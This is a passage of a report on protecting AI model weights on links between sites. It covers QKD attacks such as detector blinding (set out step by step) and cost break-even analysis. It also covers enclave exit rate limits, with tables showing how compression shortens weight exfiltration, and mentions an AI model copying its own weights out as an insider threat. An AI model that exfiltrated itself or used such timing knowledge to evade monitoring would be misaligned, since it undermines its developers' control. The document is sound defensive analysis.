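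The middle station of a twin-field link doesn't need this protection, since it never holds the key. Quantum repeaters wouldn't need it either, because they would store entangled particles and join short links into a long one without anyone measuring the key on the way. *Trapped-ion-based quantum repeater node across a 17 km metropolitan fiber* (2026) demonstrates one such node under a city, but owners cannot yet buy a chain of them. Until they can, the owner of a long route can run ML-KEM between the two ends and combine its secret with the QKD key, so that an intruder in a node also has to break ML-KEM.

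The QKD device does not encrypt the traffic. It hands its keys to a key server at its own site, which gives them to the encryptor when it asks. Many systems, including the Slovak network, use an interface that the European standards body ETSI published in 2019 as GS QKD 014:

1. The first encryptor asks its key server for a key and receives 256 random bits with an identifier.
2. It sends the identifier, but not the key, to the encryptor at the far end.
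3. The far encryptor gives the identifier to its own key server and receives the same 256 bits.
4. Both encryptors use the bits as a session key or mix them with a secret from ML-KEM.

The key server also relays keys through the trusted nodes. It is a computer running ordinary software, and an intruder there can read every key without touching the quantum equipment. The ETSI interface protects the connection between the key server and the encryptor with TLS, which should use ML-KEM here too. The cable between them should stay inside a locked room.

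### A test built for AI data centres

Ji and colleagues designed their experiment, published in *Advanced Photonics* in 2025, for connections between AI data centres. They used 3.5 kilometres of fibre with seven cores. One core carried the BB84 pulses, another carried a reference beam, and the other five could each carry 400 gigabits of data per second, or 2 terabits in total.

The separate core matters because bright data signals scatter light into the faint quantum channel. When the team raised the data signal's power above 10 milliwatts, the key rate fell only from about 229 to 168 kilobits per second. With encrypted data running, it was about 198 kilobits per second, with an error rate of 1.27 per cent. In the preprint version, the team calculated these rates from the sifted data without doing the later steps.

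Most installed fibre has only one core. Science Japan's *KDDI and Toshiba achieve multiplexed transmission of data and secret keys* (2025) describes another solution, which sent keys and 33.4 terabits of data per second through the same 80 kilometres of ordinary fibre at widely separated wavelengths.

A key rate of 229 kilobits per second is far too low for a one-time pad. Making the pad for a model the size of Mistral Large 4, which has 16.8 trillion bits, would take

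16.8 × 10¹² ÷ 229,200 ≈ 73 million seconds,

or about 2.3 years. Even the 1.5 million bits per second of the Toshiba link would take 130 days.

In practice, the keys therefore serve as AES keys. *Quantum-secured architecture promises faster, safer data links for AI-era networks* (Oxford, 2025) describes a 24-hour test in which the system made about 583 keys per second. The encryptors used one key per minute, and the system could make all 1,440 in about two and a half seconds. AES encrypted 21.6 petabits with these keys, an average of 1.9 terabytes per key, which is nearly the size of a whole model.

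The secrecy of the weights thus rests on AES-256, as it does when the key comes from ML-KEM or a courier. QKD can make it impossible to work out the key from a recording of the exchange, but an attacker who could break AES could read the weights without attacking the key exchange. Supplying keys for AES requires very little key material. *Coexisting QKD and Real-Time Encrypted High-Speed Fiber-Optic Communication* (Ramadan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changed keys as often as every 15 seconds while encrypting up to 132 gigabits per second. At that rate of key changes, one encryptor needs 17 bits of key per second, a hundredth of what the system produced. Even the 109-kilometre Slovak link could supply a new key three times a minute.

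### Attacks on the equipment

The security proof of BB84 assumes that the devices behave exactly as specified. In *An asymmetric atom-photon architecture for device-independent quantum key distribution over 25 km*, Meiers, Haen and colleagues (2026) point out that this is hard to certify in practice. Researchers have repeatedly broken systems whose devices did not behave as specified.

In 2010, Lars Lydersen, Vadim Makarov and colleagues took control of the detectors in two commercial systems, ID Quantique's Clavis2 and MagiQ's QPN 5505. A single-photon detector works at a voltage so high that one photon sets off an avalanche of current. Steady bright light lowers this voltage, and the detector then clicks only when a pulse exceeds a certain brightness. An attacker can use this "blinding" as follows:

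1. The attacker measures each of the sender's photons in a random basis.
2. The attacker sends the receiver a bright pulse with the measured polarisation, just strong enough to make one detector click.
3. If the receiver picks the attacker's basis, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks. If the receiver picks the other basis, the pulse splits between two detectors, and neither half is bright enough.

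The receiver therefore gets a bit only when its basis matches the attacker's, so the 25% error rate that should have exposed the attack never appears. The lost pulses look like normal fibre loss. The attacker listens to the announcements during sifting and ends up with the same key as the two ends. In 2011, Ilja Gerhardt and colleagues carried out this attack on a running 290-metre link at the National University of Singapore and recorded the entire key unnoticed.

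Manufacturers responded by measuring the current in the detectors and varying their sensitivity at random, so that a bright pulse would produce clicks at the wrong times. In 2016, Anqi Huang and colleagues showed that a modified attack could defeat the random variation in a commercial system. Measurement-device-independent QKD, which theorists proposed in 2012, is a more thorough remedy because it does not require trusted detectors. Both ends only send light, and all the detectors are in a middle station that an attacker may control completely. Twin-field QKD does not require trusted detectors either.

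The transmitters must still work as specified and be well shielded. In Pittaluga and colleagues' system, both transmitters lock their lasers to a reference beam from the middle station, so whoever controls the station can shine light into the transmitters. *Reference-Beam Attacks against Twin-Field Quantum Key Distribution using Optical Injection Locking* (2025) deals with such attacks.

In a Trojan-horse attack, the attacker also sends light into a device, shining a bright pulse down the fibre and analysing the weak reflection, which has passed through the component that sets the basis. In 2014, Nitin Jain and colleagues tried this on a Clavis2 and could tell the receiver's basis with more than 90 per cent accuracy from a few reflected photons. In the protocol they attacked, a variant of BB84, the basis reveals the bit. But their bright pulses also caused many false clicks in the receiver's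 detectors, and the resulting errors would have stopped the system. Three years later, Shihan Sajeed and colleagues used a longer wavelength, 1,924 nanometres, at which the detectors reacted far less. They modelled the attack at this wavelength and found that it would succeed.

Designers can block such light with isolators, which let light pass in only one direction, and with filters that stop every wavelength except the one in use. They can also add a detector for incoming light. If they can prove an upper limit on how much light still gets out, the two ends can shorten the key enough to compensate for the leak. The buyer has to check that the filters work at every wavelength the fibre carries, because the 2017 attack used one the designers had not considered.

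### Keys from devices that nobody trusts

Device-independent QKD would remove most of these assumptions. The two ends share entangled particles and measure each pair with randomly chosen settings. They then calculate a score, S, from the results. If the devices only follow instructions that somebody fixed in advance, S cannot exceed 2, while entangled particles can reach about 2.83. The closer S comes to this maximum, the less anybody else can know about the results, whoever built the devices.

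The method is extremely slow. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Device-independent quantum key distribution over 100 km with single atoms*, entangled two rubidium atoms through 11 kilometres of fibre and measured an S of 2.61. After 624 hours, they had enough data for an estimated 135,300 secret bits, or 0.06 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes 71 minutes. They also obtained a positive key rate at 100 kilometres, but only by assuming an endless run. The fibre was on spools, and all the stations were in one laboratory.

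Other groups have reached similar distances with trapped ions. *A building block of quantum repeaters for scalable quantum networks* (2026) reports 1,917 secret bits over 10 kilometres, enough for seven AES keys. Meiers and colleagues measured an S of 2.75 over 25 kilometres but did not claim a final key.

Even this kind of QKD needs an authenticated channel, and the devices must not secretly send their results out of the building. A malicious manufacturer could violate the second requirement by hiding a radio transmitter in a device.

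### Blocking the light

An attacker who cannot learn the key can still prevent the two ends from making one. They can cut the fibre or shine a little extra light into it, which raises the error rate. The devices must discard everything once that rate reaches 11 per cent, because they cannot distinguish an attack from a fault. If the quantum signal has its own fibre or core, the attacker can stop the keys while the data continues to flow.

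A store of unused keys gives the owner time to find the cause. At the 205 kilobits per second that Oxford reports for the 24-hour test, one hour produces 2.9 million keys, enough for five and a half years at one new key per minute. At that rate of use, an hour's production on the 109-kilometre Slovak link would last only about three hours. But stored keys are as exposed to theft as keys delivered by courier, so it is safer to store a few days' supply than enough for a few years.

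When the stored keys run out, the encryptors can stop the traffic, keep using the old key or switch to another method. Switching is dangerous if the other method is weaker, because an attacker can force the switch by blocking the light. Always combining the QKD key with ML-KEM mostly avoids this problem, since the encryptors can continue with ML-KEM alone and lose only one of two protections. *Robust quantum encryption demonstrated over high-speed internet network* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a test in which three companies combined QKD keys with a next-generation encryption scheme on a line with commercial traffic. The owner still has to decide in advance whether weights may cross the link while the quantum channel is down, or the staff on duty will have to decide during an attack.

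## When is quantum key distribution worth its cost?

QKD produces a key that later advances in mathematics won't help an attacker recover from a recording. A key physically carried between sites has the same advantage and needs no optical equipment, so a buyer needs another reason to choose QKD. American and European security agencies mostly advise against QKD, while China, the European Union and several other governments have paid for QKD networks.

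### Official positions

The NSA doesn't recommend QKD for national security systems and doesn't expect to approve any QKD product for them unless somebody overcomes five limitations. When it announced this guidance on 26 October 2020, the NSA (2020) called QKD impractical for the operational networks of those systems and added that owners of other systems might accept some uncertainty. The guidance is still on the agency's page *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources*, which now also refers to an algorithm policy of March 2025. The passage on QKD predates that policy, since it describes NIST's selection of post-quantum algorithms as under way, and NIST published its first standards in 2024.

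Britta Hale, who directs the Department of War's work on post-quantum cryptography, said in FedTech's *How QKD Detects Eavesdropping* (2026) that the department does not currently allow QKD for distributing keys. An AI company that builds a link to a defence site therefore cannot count on using QKD for that link.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) last revised its position on 5 August 2025, in *Quantum networking technologies*. It will not support QKD for government or military use, and it advises other organisations not to rely on QKD alone for their keys. QKD also does not count as evidence in the NCSC's standard assessment of how well an organisation protects data in transit, so a company that buys it for a British link gets no credit from an assessor who follows this guidance.

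In their joint *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* of 26 January 2024, agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden see a use for QKD only in a few niches, where the security needs justify the price and cheaper methods are not feasible. They prioritise post-quantum cryptography and pre-shared keys. In *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?*, the French agency ANSSI describes one such niche, using QKD as an extra layer of defence on point-to-point links, which include fixed links between AI sites.

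### The NSA's objections, applied to a fixed link

HEQA Security answers the NSA's objections point by point in *Why the NIST & NSA's Stance on Quantum Cryptography is Wrong*. The company sells QKD equipment, so it has a commercial interest in rebutting them, but its answers help show which objections apply to two guarded buildings connected by fibre.

The NSA's first objection is that QKD does not authenticate the sender, so the two sites also need signatures or preinstalled keys. It adds that post-quantum cryptography provides the same confidentiality for less money and with better-understood risks. HEQA replies that nobody can guarantee post-quantum algorithms will withstand future computers, that they work well alongside QKD, and that they may need costly extra computing power. The claim about computing power is wrong for a fixed link, where one ML-KEM exchange takes well under a millisecond.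 Authentication is not a serious obstacle on a fixed link, since staff can install a key at both ends. The NCSC accepts that preinstalled keys work in some controlled environments.

The NSA also objects that QKD needs special hardware and a dedicated fibre or free-space optical link, and that hardware is hard to patch. HEQA says that its device fits into a standard rack and is as easy to set up as a switch. The owner of a fixed link already has the fibre and runs special devices at both ends, so these requirements are a matter of price. Patching remains a problem, because a flawed detector may have to be replaced. HEQA also argues that only somebody with physical access to the equipment can interfere with it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the attackers who blinded detectors in Singapore did so through the fibre.

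Long routes need trusted nodes, which cost money and give insiders more places to attack. Links short enough to need no nodes avoid both problems. HEQA responds that prices are falling and that keys can travel by several paths, but the objection still applies fully to long links, where several paths would mean more nodes to guard.

According to the NSA, the security of a QKD system comes from its engineering and not from the laws of physics, and engineers can hardly test hardware to the tiny error rates that cryptography demands. HEQA says ways of validating products will become more available as the industry grows, which in effect accepts that testing is a problem for a buyer who has to decide now.

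The last objection is denial of service, since anyone who disturbs the light stops key production. HEQA calls advanced systems "in many ways impervious" to this and recommends storing unused keys. Stored keys will eventually run out, but encryptors that always mix in ML-KEM can keep traffic running without QKD. So for a short fixed link, the objections that matter are the price and the lack of validation.

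### Who has bought it

The longest networks are in Asia. The builders of China's 2,000-kilometre line between Beijing and Shanghai reported in 2021 that it served more than 150 users, including banks, power grids and government websites. HEQA puts the whole Chinese network at around 5,000 kilometres and South Korea's, which links government bodies, at 2,000, but gives no cost for either. A government may build such a network to support an industry or to prepare for a risk it cannot yet assess, so the spending is poor evidence that China already knows of a break in post-quantum cryptography, which HEQA says many experts wonder about.

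The European Union's EuroQCI programme is meant to protect government data and critical infrastructure. HEQA reports €270 million of funding in one year. Contracts show what individual parts cost. DTU's *Quantum Key Distribution Systems for Danish Quantum Communication Infrastructure* (2023) records a price of €831,900 for a 200-kilometre route between Odense and Copenhagen. Romania paid 15.03 million lei, about €3 million, for national-level equipment, according to the Publications Office of the EU. The Eagle-1 satellite is a €97 million investment.

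That last figure comes from DSIT's *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study for the British government. The researchers interviewed 38 people between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified eight organisations using QKD in the UK and nine elsewhere, mostly in finance. All the uses they found were research, test networks or pilots, and the pilots typically carried sample data or data that the business could tolerate losing. Nearly three quarters of the interviewees were in the UK and none was in China, so the study is weaker evidence about the Chinese network.

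Banks have been the most active testers. JPMorgan Chase has run a trial in the United States, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore has run one with several local banks. These trials typically protect links between data centres or core network sites, much like the links between AI clusters. One international bank told DSIT's researchers that its pilot worked technically but was mainly useful for convincing the board that the quantum threat was real. The bank is now moving its critical systems to post-quantum cryptography. A British telecoms company runs a city network with trusted nodes up to 30 kilometres apart but earns no income from it.

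### Can a buyer get a certified product?

Several users in DSIT's study said they would not extend their trials to wider operations until a trusted outside body had validated the equipment. Some of the groundwork for that validation exists. The international standard ISO/IEC 23837 sets security requirements and test methods for QKD, and Germany's BSI funded a protection profile (a list of requirements that a laboratory can evaluate a product against) for systems that use protocols such as BB84.

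The four European agencies still saw large gaps in QKD in 2024. They knew of no protocol that had gone through the kind of open standardisation that produced ML-KEM, and of no practically relevant protocol with a complete security proof written up in one place. Evaluators also lacked an agreed method for testing devices against physical attacks. The agencies note that some companies used protocols that lacked a sufficient proof and later turned out to be insecure.

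The EU is trying to close these gaps. Its tender for the preliminary design of EuroQCI's first generation includes a security assessment of European products, according to DevelopmentAid's *EUROQCI 1ST GENERATION*. Suppliers familiar with the programme told DSIT's researchers that its roadmap leads to approval by 2029 for information classified as secret. Until then, a buyer has to judge the devices largely from the manufacturer's own evidence.

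### What two links would cost

*Combining Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Key Distribution* (Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari, 2026) lists the lack of peer-reviewed deployment economics among the field's open problems, but public contracts give prices for the devices. The University of the Basque Country paid €248,568 for one photon-counting system, according to *Suministro del sistema QKD de variable discreta* (2024). A notice on TED, the EU's register of public contracts, gives €298,305 for a system in the Spanish province of Gipuzkoa. The Swedish university KTH estimated €180,000 for a system over about 20 kilometres that measures light waves instead of counting photons. The Danish route has three or four trusted nodes, and therefore four or five spans, at €166,000 to €208,000 each with two years' maintenance. A price of €250,000 per span is therefore reasonable.

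*Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026) spreads the cost of a QKD link over ten years, and the table below covers the same period. The table's other costs are assumptions. Fibre costs €1,000 per kilometre a year, maintenance costs 10 per cent of the purchase price a year, and a specialist costs €120,000 a year. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a guard works about 1,750 of them. At €50,000 a year per guard, guarding each trusted node costs €250,000 a year, excluding the building.

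| Cost over ten years | 50 km, no relays | 1,000 km, 12 relays |
|---|---|---|
| QKD devices | €250,000 for one pair | €3.25 million for 13 pairs |
| Maintenance | €250,000 | €3.25 million |
| Fibre for the quantum signal | €500,000 | €10 million |
| Specialists | €600,000 for half a post | €4.8 million for four posts |
| Guards at the relays | None | €30 million |
| Total | €1.6 million | €51.3 million |

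The long link is 20 times as long as the short one but costs 32 times as much, mainly because of the guards. Better optical equipment would save little by itself. Tayduganov, Rodimin and Fedorov (2021), in *Optimizing the deployment of quantum key distribution switch-based networks*, calculate that sharing receivers through optical switches saves up to 28 per cent. A 28 per cent saving on the long link's devices would be about €0.9 million, less than 2 per cent of the total.

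The number of relays matters much more. *Topological optimization of quantum key distribution networks* (2009) gives the cost of a chain of length L, with relays a distance ℓ apart, as

C = C_QKD × (L/ℓ) × (V/R) + C_node × (L/ℓ).

The cost of a QKD network depends on the price of a pair of devices (C_QKD), the cost of equipping and securing a node (C_node), the key rate that users need (V), and the rate that one pair can produce over a distance ℓ (R). A network that needs a lot of key should have short spans, because R falls steeply with distance and long spans would need many pairs in parallel. An AI link needs only a few bits of key per second for AES, so one pair per span is enough and the owner saves money with each relay left out.

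Twelve relays on a 1,000-kilometre link mean spans of about 77 kilometres. Tayduganov and colleagues, some of whom work for a QKD supplier, plan for eight nodes over 670 kilometres. At that spacing, the link would need about 10 relays. At the Danish spacing, it would need 19 to 24, and the guards would cost up to €60 million. Twin-field equipment with spans of 254 kilometres, as in the German test, would reduce the number of trusted relays to three, but it needs stations between them and is not yet a routine purchase.

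The short link could also be cheaper. If the quantum signal can share a fibre with the data, as KDDI and Toshiba showed over 80 kilometres, the owner saves the €500,000 cost of a separate fibre.

### The break-even rule

*Techno-Economic Feasibility Analysis of Quantum Key Distribution for Power-System Communications* (2025) adds up the costs of equipment, operation and expected losses for post-quantum cryptography alone, QKD alone and both together. The same idea gives a simple rule for adding QKD to a link. Let p₀ be the chance that an attacker reads the traffic because key establishment fails, p₁ the same chance once the link also has QKD, D the damage, and C the cost of QKD. Then QKD pays if

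(p₀ − p₁) × D > C.

Thefts from a server or an encryptor do not appear in the rule, because QKD does not prevent them.

The result depends most on what the link would use without QKD. The link's owner can run ML-KEM-1024 and HQC in software and have couriers deliver a key every 90 days, so QKD is fairly compared with this combination rather than with ML-KEM alone. At an assumed €2,000 per delivery, the couriers cost €8,000 a year, a twentieth of the yearly cost of QKD on the short link.

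Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ML-KEM has a 10 per cent chance of failing while the data is sensitive, and that HQC then has a 30 per cent chance of failing too. Suppose further that somebody has a 5 per cent chance of stealing the carried keys. The chance that all three fail is

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or 0.15 per cent.

QKD can fail as well. If its devices have a 10 per cent chance of hiding a usable flaw, it prevents nine tenths of these cases on the short link. On the long link, the attacker can also break into a relay. At 1 per cent per relay per year, the chance that all 12 stay safe for ten years is only 30 per cent, so QKD prevents about 27 per cent of the cases. This counts any intrusion as a failure, which is harsh, since an intruder sees only the keys that pass while they are there. For damage of €1 billion, the expected savings are as follows:

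| Link | Saving compared with ML-KEM alone | Saving compared with ML-KEM, HQC and a carried key | Cost of QKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | €90 million | €1.35 million | €1.6 million |
| 1,000 km | €27 million | €0.4 million | €51.3 million |

QKD on the short link looks like an excellent investment compared with ML-KEM alone, but it narrowly fails to pay for itself compared with the cheap combination. It would break even with that combination if the damage were about €1.2 billion, roughly six times the estimate RAND cites for the cost of training Gemini Ultra. On the long link, QKD doesn't pay for itself in either comparison, and the damage would have to be about €127 billion for it to break even with the cheap combination. Even if it never failed, QKD would save only €1.5 million there.

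Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the conclusion for the short link depends heavily on them. If a break of ML-KEM made a break of HQC 60 per cent likely instead of 30, the saving would double to €2.7 million and QKD would be worth its cost. If the chance of stealing the carried keys were 1 per cent, the saving would fall to €270,000. On the long link, the saving would have to be over 100 times larger for QKD to be worth its cost.

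The difference p₀ − p₁ could even be negative. The NCSC warns that combining quantum and classical equipment adds complexity and gives attackers more to attack. A badly protected key server that also handles the other keys could make the link less safe than it was without QKD.

### Where QKD can pay

By this calculation, QKD may be worth buying for only a narrow set of links. These have no trusted nodes, which limits them to about 100 kilometres, the usual reach of commercial systems according to the European agencies. Some interviewees for DSIT's report put the limit nearer 30 kilometres, so the owner should measure the loss in the fibre before ordering.

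QKD is worth its cost only if the sites at both ends are already hard to break into. Suppose that an intruder has a 5 per cent chance over ten years of copying the weights from a server. Halving that risk would lower the chance of theft by 2.5 percentage points, more than 18 times the reduction from QKD on the short link, so the owner should spend the first million euros on securing the sites.

The traffic must also need to stay secret for longer than anyone can be confident in the mathematics behind conventional key exchange. Classified training data that must stay secret for 25 years meets this condition, but weights that lose most of their value in a year don't.

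Finally, QKD is worth its cost only if the owner wants new keys more often than couriers can reasonably bring them. On the short link, QKD costs €160,000 a year, which would pay for 80 deliveries, or one every four to five days. An owner who is content with a new key each week or month is therefore better off with couriers. On the long link, a delivery might cost €5,000, so QKD's €5.1 million a year would pay for nearly three deliveries a day.

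A critic can reply that the last condition almost never holds. A courier can deliver ten years of hourly keys on one small memory device, and the encryptors can mix in a fresh ML-KEM secret every night. New keys from QKD then help only against an attacker who has copied the stored keys and can also break ML-KEM and HQC. Such an attacker could probably get into an encryptor or bribe an administrator. ANSSI adds that spending on QKD should not weaken the defence against today's attacks, the vast majority of which do not exploit weaknesses in cryptography. This argument is convincing for a private company that wants to protect its weights.

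The case against QKD is less convincing for a government whose traffic must stay secret for decades and whose sites are already well protected. John Walker betrayed the US Navy for 17 years by copying stored keys. QKD leaves fewer keys in storage, and nobody has to carry them between sites. It reduces the risk of such copying but doesn't remove it, because the encryptors and key servers still hold keys briefly.

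The sceptical advice from the NSA, the European agencies and the NCSC assumes that people understand the risks of post-quantum algorithms better than those of QKD, but their papers all predate the lattice results of November 2026. *Rigorous Security Proofs for Practical Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) argues that QKD does more than counter Shor's algorithm, because it adds a different kind of protection against future attacks of any sort, including those run on ordinary computers. ML-KEM has to resist attack for as long as recorded traffic must stay secret, whereas QKD devices have to resist it only while they make and hold the key.

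A carried key also remains secure if mathematics advances, and it costs far less, so this argument is a better reason to avoid relying on algorithms alone than to buy QKD. It supports QKD only where the owner also needs frequent new keys. The analyst Sandy Carielli told FedTech that the most likely customer has two high-security data centres and "a single pipe between them", though she also called the technology limited, costly and to some extent unproven. An owner in that position can postpone the decision by using encryptors that support ETSI's interface for QKD keys. These can run on ML-KEM and carried keys now, and the owner can add the optical devices once an independent laboratory has certified them.

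## Should the weights cross a network at all?

ML-KEM, carried keys and QKD all protect weights sent over fibre. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 would keep most weights off the fibre. It allows encrypted links between a company's sites, but the most valuable models can leave a site only on encrypted disks, so an attacker who taps the fibre cannot record those models' weights. However, the company may have to give up training one model at several sites.

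### The enclave and its narrow exit

The draft describes a company network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, and each link between sites has two encryptors in series at each end. The network includes weight enclaves, which contain the models that the company has chosen for SL5 protection and the systems that need direct access to their weights. These systems train the models, run them or study their inner workings. Other work takes place outside the enclaves, including experiments that the models design.

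The wider network exists partly because researchers don't live next to data centres. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert. Under the draft, they can work from a guarded office in a city and receive an enclave's results over an encrypted link.

Each enclave has to fit into a single facility. The draft leaves open whether it needs its own rack, room or building. A company may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data, but the company has to screen it before letting it in. Software must pass tests and be signed before it runs inside an enclave.

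The draft also requires an enclave's traffic, even when encrypted, to run through a protected distribution system, such as hardened conduit with alarms, when it leaves the guarded zone. US rules for rooms that hold classified information require this only for unencrypted traffic. Few companies could build such a conduit over hundreds of kilometres. The draft's summary mentions the requirement only for nearby connections, but the rule itself sets no limit on distance, so it is unclear how an enclave's results may reach a distant office.

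### How long a theft takes

The time needed to copy a model out of an enclave is its size divided by the outgoing rate. A model the size of Mistral Large 4 has 16.8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, it takes

16.8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 16.8 million seconds,

or about 194 days. At 10 megabits per second, it takes about 19 days. Thiergart and colleagues don't choose a rate. They want each company to set one according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects, and they list the exact threshold as an open question.

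Compression makes the threshold harder to choose. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) claims that a thief could make the file 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality.

| Outgoing limit | Full file | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.3 years | 122 days | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 194 days | 12 days | 1.9 days |
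| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 29 hours | 4.7 hours |

Brown and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so the higher figure is uncertain for a frontier model. If it is right, the company would have to lower the limit to 10 kilobits per second for the theft to take 194 days again. At about four bytes per token, that limit allows roughly 300 tokens per second, shared among everyone who uses the enclave.

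A slow theft gives the defenders more time to notice. If they have a 1 per cent chance of detecting it each day, a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability 0.99ᵀ. This probability is 14 per cent for 194 days, 89 per cent for 12 days and 98 per cent for two. The thief also shares the exit with legitimate traffic. If the thief can use only a tenth of the capacity without disturbing that traffic, every time in the table becomes ten times longer.

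If defenders stop the transfer halfway, the thief still has half the file. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, which is plausible because a model uses different weights for different tokens. But a thief with enough computing power might be able to retrain a missing part. If three quarters of the file were enough, the thief would need 146 days instead of 194.

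The limit works only if the enclave's legitimate output is much smaller than the model, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave can send out about 2.7 billion tokens a day, which may be enough for a laboratory that uses the model for its own research. A public service that produced a trillion tokens a day would need 370 megabits per second, at which rate an attacker could send out the uncompressed model in less than 13 hours. The draft suggests ways to reduce the output, such as removing the model's reasoning from its answers, sending totals instead of raw results, or sending only the plan of an experiment and having a weaker model outside carry it out. These measures suit a research laboratory better than a company with millions of customers.

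### What training at several sites sends

A company may not find enough electricity in one place for a large training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over data centres near 23 existing gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Microsoft already promotes its network for training across sites. Its executive Scott Guthrie, quoted in *multicluster training*, puts the capacity between the company's AI data centres at up to 400 terabits per second. That would be enough to move a model the size of Mistral Large 4 in 0.04 seconds, but the figure is for the whole network and doesn't show how much data one training run sends.

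In ordinary multi-site training, the sites exchange gradients after every step, and each site waits for the others. NVIDIA puts the delay between regions at 20 milliseconds or more in many cases. Encryptors add only microseconds to that delay, and the volume of data is the larger obstacle.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe how Google reduces it:

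1. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data.
2. The system divides the weights into 24 fragments. After each training step, the sites send one of these fragments to a central program, the synchronizer.
3. The synchronizer compares the fragments with its own earlier version. In the simplest form of the method, it averages the changes:

   Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₘ)] ÷ m,

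   where θ is the earlier version and θ₁ to θₘ are the versions from the m sites.
4. It uses Δ to compute a new version of the fragment and sends this to every site. The sites keep training while they wait, and they replace their own version when the new one arrives.

Each fragment therefore crosses the network once every 24 steps. The team simulated a model with 5 billion weights at eight sites and calculated the bandwidth needed for the chips to spend 95 per cent of their time computing. The last column scales the figures for five-second steps up to the size of Mistral Large 4, on the assumption that traffic grows in proportion to the number of weights.

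| Method | One-second steps | Five-second steps | Five-second steps, 1.05 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 198 gigabits/s | 40 gigabits/s | 8,400 gigabits/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits per weight | 3.3 gigabits/s | 0.68 gigabits/s | 143 gigabits/s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits per weight | 0.84 gigabits/s | 0.17 gigabits/s | 36 gigabits/s |

At the larger size, the ordinary method would need twenty-one 400-gigabit links, while the new one would use only part of one link. The team also trained a real model with 12 billion weights at eight sites across the United States, which needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions (Google DeepMind, 2026). Ordinary training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, but the team had not reserved extra bandwidth for it, which a company planning a large run would do.

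In the team's tests, models with up to 9 billion weights performed about as well as ordinarily trained ones. Mistral Large 4 is more than a hundred times that size. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which such methods became more effective as models grew, so the savings may carry over to frontier models.

Decoupled DiLoCo sends less data than ordinary gradient exchange, but the data is more useful to an eavesdropper because it contains the weights themselves. Someone who can read ordinary gradient traffic still needs a checkpoint to reconstruct the model. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a full set of weights crosses the network every 24 steps, or every two minutes if each step takes five seconds. The fragments come from slightly different moments, but together they should be close to a working model. The synchronizer also holds a complete copy, so it needs the same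 protection as the training clusters.

With this method, if an encryptor fails closed, the site behind it can continue training alone and catch up later, while the other sites carry on without it. The operators are then under less pressure to bypass the broken device. After a long outage, the site has to copy the weights and the training algorithm's working memory from another site, a transfer about three times the size of the model.

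None of this traffic fits through an enclave's exit. Even the version that uses the least bandwidth needs 36,000 times what a 1-megabit limit allows. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that at 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed, the largest model that could exchange full gradients within ten minutes would have 600 million weights.

### Is the draft right to distrust long links?

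Thiergart and colleagues don't claim to know that long-distance links are unsafe, and they invite evidence that might change the rule. Public testing can hardly settle the question, because a laboratory checks a device against the attacks it knows, and the attacker in the draft is years ahead of public knowledge. Intelligence agencies may know more about what such an attacker can do, but they have good reasons not to publish what they know.

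The rule's main advantage is that it limits the damage when other defences fail. If an attacker steals the session keys from both encryptors on a link that carries weights at 400 gigabits per second, an accomplice at the cable can read a whole model in 42 seconds. If the link carries only the output of a rate-limited enclave, the accomplice gets the model's answers but not its weights. The limit also slows down an insider who tries to copy the weights out, including an AI model copying itself, which the draft counts as a kind of insider. Thiergart argued in her talk that every addition to a system gives attackers more to attack. A rate limit in hardware is simple, so it adds very little.

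However, if a company had to train at one site and couldn't get 10 gigawatts of power there, it would have to train a smaller model or wait, while its competitors used several sites. It may also be putting its effort in the wrong place, because an attacker may find it easier to bribe an administrator or break into a server than to defeat two good encryptors. Better chips would also weaken the case for keeping training at one site. If the AI chips themselves decrypted the weights, as the draft proposes, an attacker who defeated both encryptors would still find only encrypted data.

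Moving the finished model only on disks achieves little if the company trained it over fast links between sites, because the weights will already have crossed the network thousands of times. The company therefore has to decide before training starts whether to use those links. For a model that needs protection from the most capable states, the draft's caution seems right until someone can show that the links are safe. For other models, two encryptors and strong key establishment are a reasonable basis for training at several sites.

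The draft mentions one way to train at several sites without fast links, which it calls speculative. Couriers would exchange gradients on disks once a day during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from their scores. This kind of training tolerates long gaps between exchanges better than most, because a site can spend much of its time producing answers with slightly outdated weights. But if each step takes five seconds, the sites would synchronize only once every 17,280 steps, 720 times less often than in Google's experiments.

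### Sending a disk

For a finished model, the disk route costs only a few hours. A careful transfer between two enclaves could go as follows:

1. Two authorised employees have a server in the first enclave sign the model and encrypt it with a new 256-bit AES key.
2. They copy the encrypted file to a disk and seal the disk in a numbered bag. The key stays in the enclave.
3. Two couriers drive the disk to the second enclave, where staff check the seal and confirm its arrival.
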